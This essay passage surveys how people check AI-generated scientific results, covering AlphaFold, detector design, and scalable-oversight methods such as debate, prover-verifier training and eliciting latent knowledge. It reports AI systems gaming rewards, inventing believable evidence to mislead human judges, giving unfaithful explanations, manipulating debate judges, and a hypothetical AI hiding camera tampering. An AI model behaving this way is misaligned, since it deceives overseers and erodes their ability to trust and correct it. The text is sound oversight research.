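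The search program, Urania, begins with thousands of settings, many of them random. It runs 1,000 searches in parallel, each making small changes that improve a design's score, and it tends to pick the better designs to improve further. It also tries removing parts and leaves them out if the score hardly changes. The score comes from Finesse, a program that simulates how light and noise travel through a detector. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

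The simulated test had two weaknesses. Finesse calculated a detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, and when the team used fewer, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at the tested frequencies, which would score well but be nearly useless as detectors. The score also left out thermal noise, the tiny jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated this noise for its simplified designs, some had far too much, so the team had to repeat the optimisation with the shortest allowed light path raised from 10 centimetres to 5 metres.

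The team caught both problems because it knew what to look for. A search that tries millions of designs will tend to find ones that work only because of errors in the simulation, and if nobody knows why a design works, it is harder to guess which effect missing from the simulation would ruin it.

The team found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even after the team had tuned Voyager for the same purpose. (The paper gives the total as 50, but its numbers for the separate targets add up to 59.) In simulation, the best designs are about three to five times as sensitive in their target ranges. Quanta Magazine reports a gain of 10 to 15%, but that is Adhikari's estimate of how much better LIGO would have been if its builders had had the AI's insights.

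Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. One sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before detection, a trick that took months to understand and turned out to resemble theoretical ideas that Russian physicists had published decades earlier. Another uses 10-gram mirrors that move under the pressure of the light and amplify the signal about a thousandfold. To make the third simple enough to explain, the team had to accept half the sensitivity of the original. The team put all the designs in a public "Zoo" for others to study, but the paper has no comparable explanation for most of them.

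Nobody has built any of these detectors. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) points out that changing a single number can alter a design's quality by several orders of magnitude, so they would need precise construction. An explanation can make testing cheaper. Physicists who know that a design depends on its 10-gram mirrors can build that part on a laboratory bench and see whether it amplifies a signal. With an unexplained design, they might have to build the whole detector to learn anything.

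### AlphaFold without a theory of folding

Biologists have no general principle that explains how a protein's sequence determines its shape, so they cannot check AlphaFold's predictions against a theory, as Krenn's team checked its design against quantum mechanics. Instead, they compare the predictions with measured structures. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold2 did far better than its competitors in 2020. The test was independent, because the teams had not seen the answers, and severe, because a protein could fold in so many ways that a close match is very unlikely to be luck.

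AlphaFold also estimates its own errors. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the predicted structure around it should match a measured one. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and one below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. A second measure estimates how accurately AlphaFold has placed one part of the protein relative to another, since two well-predicted halves can still be at the wrong angle. According to Google DeepMind, biologists value AlphaFold partly for these scores, which help them decide when to use another method.

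*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* accepts that AlphaFold produces knowledge but raises a difficulty about individual predictions. Someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins still does not know that her own ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing how often AlphaFold is right does not amount to scientific knowledge that a particular protein has the predicted shape. AlphaFold's confidence scores weaken the comparison, because lottery tickets have no scores that distinguish likely winners from the rest. The difficulty remains, however, because some predictions with high scores are also wrong.

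For many purposes, a biologist does not need to decide whether she knows a protein's structure. Suppose she uses a predicted shape to choose 50 molecules that might bind to the protein, then tests them in the laboratory. If the shape is wrong, most of the molecules will probably fail, and she will lose some time and money. The test keeps her from believing that a molecule binds when it does not. But it does not show whether the shape was right, and it cannot identify a good molecule that she left out because the shape was wrong.

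Measured structures can also check only a small share of AlphaFold's predictions. Laboratories had determined about 170,000 structures by 2020, at a cost of about $20 billion, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million, or roughly 1,200 for each measured one. The measured proteins are not a random sample, because some proteins are much easier to measure than others. AlphaFold's record is therefore best for the kinds of proteins that are easy to measure, for which biologists have the least need of predictions. They should be more careful with proteins unlike any that a laboratory has measured.

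### What happens when there are a thousand hypotheses

So far each test has concerned one design or one prediction. AI systems can produce many more hypotheses than this, and then most of those that pass can be false, even when the test is good.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds that might slow a disease, and 10 of them do. A laboratory test detects 80% of the compounds that work (its *power*) and has a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, 8 of the 10 effective compounds pass, and so do 49.5 of the 990 ineffective ones. Only about 14% of the compounds that pass actually work (8 / 57.5).

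The table shows what changes this percentage.

| Procedure | Effective compounds that pass | Useless compounds that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Independent repeat of every pass | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Repeat in which half of the false positives recur | 6.4 | 24.8 | 21% |
| One test, with 100 effective compounds in the 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

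Repeating the test adds only about 58 tests to the original 1,000, but it also loses some of the effective compounds, leaving fewer than 7 of the 10. The repeat has to be independent of the first test. If both tests use the same contaminated cells, many of the false positives will recur, as in the third row, and the repeat will achieve little. The source's record matters too. If ten times as many of the proposed compounds are effective, as in the last row, a single test does almost as well as two did before.

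The assumption that 1% of the hypotheses are true is only illustrative, but low success rates do occur. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia attempted 700 open mathematical problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 137 of the 200 answers that people could clearly evaluate were wrong, and that only 6.5% were useful. Newer systems probably do better, but answers in other fields are harder to check than those in mathematics.

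### The shortage of checking

A laboratory that can run 100 tests a year would need ten years to test the 1,000 compounds once. If the AI system proposed 9,000 more, the laboratory could test only 1% of the total each year. The extra compounds would help little unless someone could pick out the promising ones before testing.

Google DeepMind argues that science is heading in this direction. In a July 2026 report based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, it concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, still at an early stage and suited only to some fields. Robots can run many studies at once, but cells still take time to grow and a ten-year study still takes at least ten years.

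This is informed opinion more than measurement. Neither the report nor Cory-Wright, who makes the same case, gives a figure for how many hypotheses are waiting to be tests or how fast that number is growing. Google DeepMind also sells AI tools to scientists, but that gives it little obvious reason to exaggerate an obstacle to their usefulness. The basic claim is plausible because AI has greatly reduced the work of proposing a hypothesis but not the work of running a clinical trial.

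A promising result can need much more testing, as the report's own success story shows. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. However, if the two effective drugs were randomly distributed among the five, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The result is good evidence about the two drugs' effects on liver cells, but it does not yet show that they help patients, and it is only weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz.

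Some of the shortage would cost little to fix. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a finding was new, though the reviewers who classified the systems agreed less well on that question. Keeping and publishing a log is much cheaper than building a laboratory, and without a log, people have to spend some of the scarce testing time working out what the system did.

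### When a treatment works and nobody knows why

Using general anaesthesia is reasonable even though nobody can fully explain how it works. The alternative is to operate on someone who is awake. An anaesthetist can see within minutes whether the patient is unconscious, adjusts the dose throughout the operation, and can rely on the effect wearing off. Lithium takes longer to judge because the mania it treats can also subside by itself. Doctors therefore needed controlled trials to show that it helped. The harmful dose is not far above the useful one, but doctors can measure the amount in a patient's blood without knowing what lithium does in the brain.

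*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* makes a similar point about paracetamol. Scientists can know that it reduces fever without knowing how, but they cannot know that it will work for a particular patient on a particular day. This matters little in practice, because the patient's temperature will soon show whether it has worked.

An unexplained treatment can become more dangerous under new conditions. In the late 1940s, some American heart patients on low-salt diets used lithium chloride instead of table salt. It poisoned several of them, and some died. A body short of sodium retains more lithium, so the same diet that led patients to use a salt substitute made lithium more dangerous to them. Foreseeing this required knowing how the kidneys handle lithium, not how lithium affects mood. People who act on a result they cannot explain may therefore not need to understand the whole mechanism,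 but they do need to know what would change the effect.

A drug trial can miss a rare harm even when conditions stay the same, just as a test on 10,000 scans can miss a rare tumour. If a treatment kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably include no deaths from it, but about 100 people will die if a million take it. Some people, for example, inherit a condition that makes certain anaesthetics cause a sudden and sometimes fatal rise in body temperature. Doctors recognised this condition only around 1960, after more than a century of anaesthesia. If doctors knew how a treatment caused harm, they might be able to work out which patients to watch.

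But relying on a mechanism can also lead to mistakes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. A treatment therefore needs a trial even when there is a plausible explanation for why it should work, and an unexplained treatment that has done well in trials may deserve more confidence than an untested one with a good explanation.

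The argument from independent testing fails when the test itself could do irreversible harm. If an AI system proposes a change that would make a virus spread more easily, making the virus to test the hypothesis is dangerous whether or not the hypothesis is true. Or suppose a system designs a gene to spread through wild mosquitoes and stop them from carrying malaria. Researchers can study the gene in caged mosquitoes, but only a release would show what it does in the wild, and nobody could undo the release. If no one can explain why the gene should stay in one species, the cage results are a poor reason to release it. The researchers could ask for a version that dies out after a few generations and test that first.

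## Judging the explanations of a system more capable than the judge

Before releasing the mosquitoes, the researchers would want to ask the AI system why its gene should stay in one species. A proof checker can't settle that question, and the decisive experiment is the release itself, so the system's explanation would be a large part of their evidence, even though they would know less about the subject than the system does. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. Most were developed for training, where the judge's verdicts become the system's rewards, but some could also help a person who only has to decide whether to believe an answer.

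### Persuasive, correct and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. A persuasive explanation may be wrong, and even a correct one may not be faithful. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 2,047 is a prime number. The system might answer that it is, because 2,047 is 2^11 − 1, 11 is prime, and numbers made in this way from a prime are prime, as 3, 7, 31 and 127 are. This is persuasive but wrong. Or it might answer that 2,047 is 23 × 89, which is correct and easy to check. But if the system did no division and reproduced an entry from a list in its training data, "23 × 89" explains why the number is not prime without explaining how the system reached its answer. Saying that the answer came from a list would be faithful, but would give the user much less basis for judging whether the answer is right.

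*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction. It calls an output *legible* if people can check whether it is correct, regardless of the reasoning behind it, and holds that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. This seems right for an explanation as complete as 23 × 89. An explanation of why a gene is safe will have gaps, which the researchers can fill only by trusting the system. If the system cites a feature of the gene but reached its conclusion because most of the articles it learned from were optimistic, the researchers would want to know.

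Persuasiveness used to be better evidence of correctness than it is now. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes models more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each passage question and ten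 for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

The training barely improved the answers, but people approved of them more often. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
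| Passages, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and people accept 80% of the correct ones both before and after training. In the first row, an accepted answer would then be correct 66% of the time before training and 55% afterwards.

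The people spent at least as long on the answers from after training, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The models misled people much less often when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. This suggests rewarding correct outcomes wherever someone can check them, but that does not help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

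These models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the time limits were tight. An expert with a week might do much better, but would also be facing a much more capable system.

### Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers usually cannot determine a model's reasons from its inner workings, so they test whether its explanations are faithful by changing something in the prompt. If the change alters the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the change. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

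Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and that of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about 39%. The companies have since replaced both models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method also detects only influences that researchers thought to plant, so even a newer model that mentions every planted hint may omit something else.

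An unfaithful explanation need not be dishonest. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that someone may reach a true conclusion by intuition and then need a different argument to convince people who lack that intuition. A chess grandmaster who sees at once that a move is bad may need several minutes to find the variation that proves it. The variation is good evidence about the move, although it does not describe how she judged it.

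### The diamond in the vault

A model may also have information that it doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one, the diamond disappears and somebody tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict this video, the model had to take the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside the model. The problem of training a model to report such information honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge.

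A natural first approach is to give the model a component that answers questions, called a reporter, and train it on simple cases in which people know what happened. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the model's own information into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief clumsily covers the camera, both report a problem. But if the tampering would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

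The training cannot include cases that fool people, because people would label them wrongly. The two reporters agree on all the other cases, so correct answers don't show which one the training has produced. Goldman's likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many correct answers the reporter gives. If the labellers make occasional mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

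None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the model has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they count a training method as inadequate if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. The vault example doesn't show how likely failure is, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to believe an answer. It is still a reason not to infer too much from a system's honesty on questions people can check.

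In 2021 they were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. A later note, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes an approach that looks for signs that the model is predicting a safe-looking diamond for an abnormal reason. Work by Wen and colleagues suggests that such signs can be hard to read. They tried a detector that looks for traces of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary approval training.

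### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the judge. The two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

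Suppose one system, Alice, claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers. The judge can look up any one of the numbers but does not have time to add them all. Alice's total is too high by 7. Another system, Bob, challenges it, so Alice has to state the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512. If these do not add up to her total, the judge rejects it. If they do, at least one of them must be false, because two true sums would add up to the true total. Bob names a false one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after 10 rounds to one. Alice is now claiming, say, that the 700th number is 43. The judge looks it up and finds 36.

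The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A million numbers would take 20 rounds. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given correct sums throughout, and Bob could not have led the judge to an incorrect sum. Irving and colleagues use the same method to determine how many primes there are below a very large number.

The method works only if:

- Bob can tell which half is false in every round.
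- Bob wants to beat Alice and does not cooperate with her.
- Alice cannot change her earlier statements.
- The judge adds correctly and can check the last number for herself.

The condition on Bob's ability is the most demanding. If only one number is wrong and Bob picks the false half 90% of the time at each of the ten steps, he reaches the wrong number in 35% of debates (0.9^10). If he has to guess, he reaches it in about one debate in a thousand. Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their mathematical result by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees a single answer and hears no opponent could settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions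 are easy to check. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Ordinary questions can't be divided into parts as neatly as sums can. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge could feel sure of Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, so if she stopped as soon as she felt sure, her choice would depend on when that happened. The debate should continue until neither system expects another reply to change her mind, which assumes that they can predict how she will react.

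### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, on physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters tried several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. New rules could prevent these tricks. For example, the honest debater could question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later part of the debate, to commit the opponent to one meaning.

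They found no rule that dealt with *obfuscated arguments*. In such an argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so there must be a flaw, but neither can find it. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Simple tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because finding the false part every time would amount to factorising the number.

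Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge, who could notice that one side offers a proof that the test works while the other only divides up an unsolved problem. The arguments about physics were harder to dismiss. An honest argument can also be long, with a conclusion that depends on every step. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater calls it sound, the other insists it contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is fine.

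A judge learns more from checking a sample of an argument's steps when it would take many flaws to ruin the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and she checks 20 at random. If a single flawed step is enough to ruin the conclusion, she has only a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 flawed steps, and there are 100, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be supported by either kind.

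One account traces the problem to concepts that the judge lacks. An expert can be rightly confident of far more than she can prove to a layperson, because she would have to replace each of her concepts with a long explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computation. When an argument that is short in an AI system's own terms is put into a form people can judge, it may become too long for the system to feasibly write out. The system may be unable to find a flaw in that long version, even though it knows the subject well.

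### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She wins an amount equal to the size of his error if she is right, and loses that amount if she is wrong. The chosen claim can be divided again in later rounds, and a person judges the last claim.

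Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of four smaller claims is false, and neither system knows which. Bob gives each smaller claim a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0). But if all four claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 every time. Under these rules, Alice's average gain therefore distinguishes a sound argument from an obfuscated one, even though Bob gives the same probabilities in both cases.

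An honest Alice is certain of a reward only if she can answer every smaller question that could come up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot change the conclusion much. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most studies did. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to make her claim false. So if each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this argument is stable with a factor of 4, since the chance of error grows at most fourfold. An argument in which all of 1,000 steps must be right has a factor of 1,000. Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right and still treat the conclusion as doubtful,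 and Alice gains only 0.001 by showing that he was wrong about one step.

The rules reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is cautious, but it excludes many arguments of the kind people find in mathematics. Long chains also weaken the incentive to be honest. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward can be as low as 1/s^(r+1), where s is the stability factor and r is the number of rounds. For the sum of 1,024 numbers, s is 2 and r is 10, which gives 1/2,048. The guarantee that Bob can resist a dishonest Alice allows him computation that grows very fast with the number of smaller claims per round. One term in the bound is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten.

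The result therefore reduces the problem of obfuscated arguments without removing it. It also depends on training reaching the equilibrium described by the theorem, which has to be tested by experiment. The paper is also an example of how a long argument can go wrong, because the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong due to a mistake in how it defined stability. Three of the July 2026 version's six authors found and corrected the error.

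### Experiments with human judges

In the early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that was hidden from the judge. It helped less consistently when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is the normal situation of someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Comparisons with debate often make consultancy look worse than it is in ordinary use, because experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

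*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

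The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks because the group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. This was partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. If the debates had only reduced everyone to guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%, so only the last 7.6 points suggest that people learned which side was right. The consultancy group started at 51.3% and could not have gained in this way. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as the benefit carrying over, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for that increase, so the data are no evidence that it was more than chance.

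When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong, even when those who were right had been more confident.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied debates in which one side argues manipulatively. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a tactic that exploits people's attachment to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that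 side was right. A suspect's chance of being found guilty therefore differed by about 17 points depending on which side was manipulative.

The true effect could be from about 3 to 14 points, and the experiment was too small to show that any one of the four tactics works by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average manipulative argument may have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training would reward any tactic that persuades the judge, including tactics nobody has thought to test.

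The judge in these experiments knows that one of the two sides is wrong, but in practice she often faces a system that is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds that giving people useful help in that situation is surprisingly hard.

### Training AI systems to be easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make explanations easier to judge. They had a language model, the prover, solve school mathematics problems with known answers, and a smaller model, the verifier, judge the solutions. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that did. They trained the next round's verifier on solutions from both.

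As training went on, people checking the solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, even though only a small AI model had decided what counted as convincing. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work, so the training made honest solutions easier to confirm without making people better at catching dishonest ones. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

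That method needs problems with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics without telling it which answers were correct, using only rewards from a weaker AI judge. (RLAIF is like RLHF, except that an AI model does the judging.) In the ordinary version, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had found the same thing with human judges and a much less capable model. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read its criticisms before deciding. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for the right answers.

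Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues admit that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. That could be a serious loss on subjects harder than competition mathematics.

A critic helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles, using the weaker model of each pair as the judge. Debate improved the verdicts in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and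 the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony, summarising it without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit Lackey's view that an expert's word is something to weigh, at least when the judge can check part of it.

### How many checks are enough?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person who checks an AI system's claim step by step and may make mistakes. What she can conclude depends on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often she carries out a check incorrectly. Suppose these rates are 30% and 10%. At worst, a false claim then passes a check 40% of the time, and passes five independent checks only about 1% of the time. However, she may also make a mistake while checking a true claim, and the chance of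 at least one mistake in five checks is 41%, so she should repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim. The checks also have to be independent of one another.

Nobody could estimate the first of these rates for the mosquito gene, because there is no set of past releases with known results to test the checks on. The researchers could ask a second AI system to criticise the explanation, preferably one with a record of finding real errors in similar work. But if the case for safety depends on hundreds of steps all being right, the second system's failure to find a flaw would be weak evidence that there is none. The researchers could learn more by asking the first system to predict in detail how caged mosquitoes will respond, including some results that would be surprising if its explanation were wrong, and then running the experiments.

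## Relying on AI as much as its accuracy warrants

Even after questioning the AI system and running every possible cage experiment, the researchers with the mosquito gene would have to decide how far to rely on its answers. They could make a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how often people make each mistake, mostly on small tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, because they can only score people on questions with known answers.

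### Confidence, trust and reliance

An AI model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A user's trust is calibrated if she thinks the system is about as accurate as it really is. "Trust" in these experiments is only an attitude and does not involve holding anyone to a commitment. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting each AI output that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong.

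Even when a model's confidence and a user's trust both match the model's accuracy, the user may still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence. A user who believes that figure knows to expect about 15 wrong answers in the next 100, but not which ones to reject. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a 2020 experiment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that showing people an AI's confidence scores calibrated their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

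People's stated trust in an AI is also a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. In a study from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects the claims in a chatbot's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 people who used the interface said they trusted the chatbot less, but their reliance on it did not change significantly, perhaps because they had little time to edit its text.

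### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 85. She answers each question first, then sees the AI's answer and may change her own.

| First answers | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 61 | Keeps her answer | 61 |
| She is wrong, the AI is right | 24 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
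| She is right, the AI is wrong | 9 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Together they get 79 right, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this behaviour with two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI is right, here 12 of 24 cases, or 50%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI is wrong, here 6 of 9 cases, or 67%. Both ratios leave out the 67 cases in which she and the AI agree from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell then whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgement.

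If she had always followed the AI, she would have got 85 right. Even if she had held firm in all nine cases, she would have got only 82. To beat the AI while still holding firm in six, she would have had to switch in at least 19 of the 24.

Her choices about when to follow the AI were slightly better than random. She followed it in 15 of the 33 disagreements, and if she had picked those 15 at random, she would have got about 77 cases right on average. Telling good advice from bad therefore gained her about two cases, but she lost about eight by following the AI in fewer than half of the disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers should separate how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad, and that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions.

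Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so the person in the example fails to meet their standard. This standard can be too demanding, because a person who cannot tell when a more accurate AI is wrong does best to follow it every time, and the pair then only equals the AI. Schemmer and colleagues accept that always following the AI is right when its errors are random. When nobody can follow a result, even systematic errors may look random to the people who have to catch them.

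### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The analysis compared these results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result in the 100-case example is therefore typical.

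The average covers two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team tested the same set-up on two tasks, with an equally accurate AI for each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

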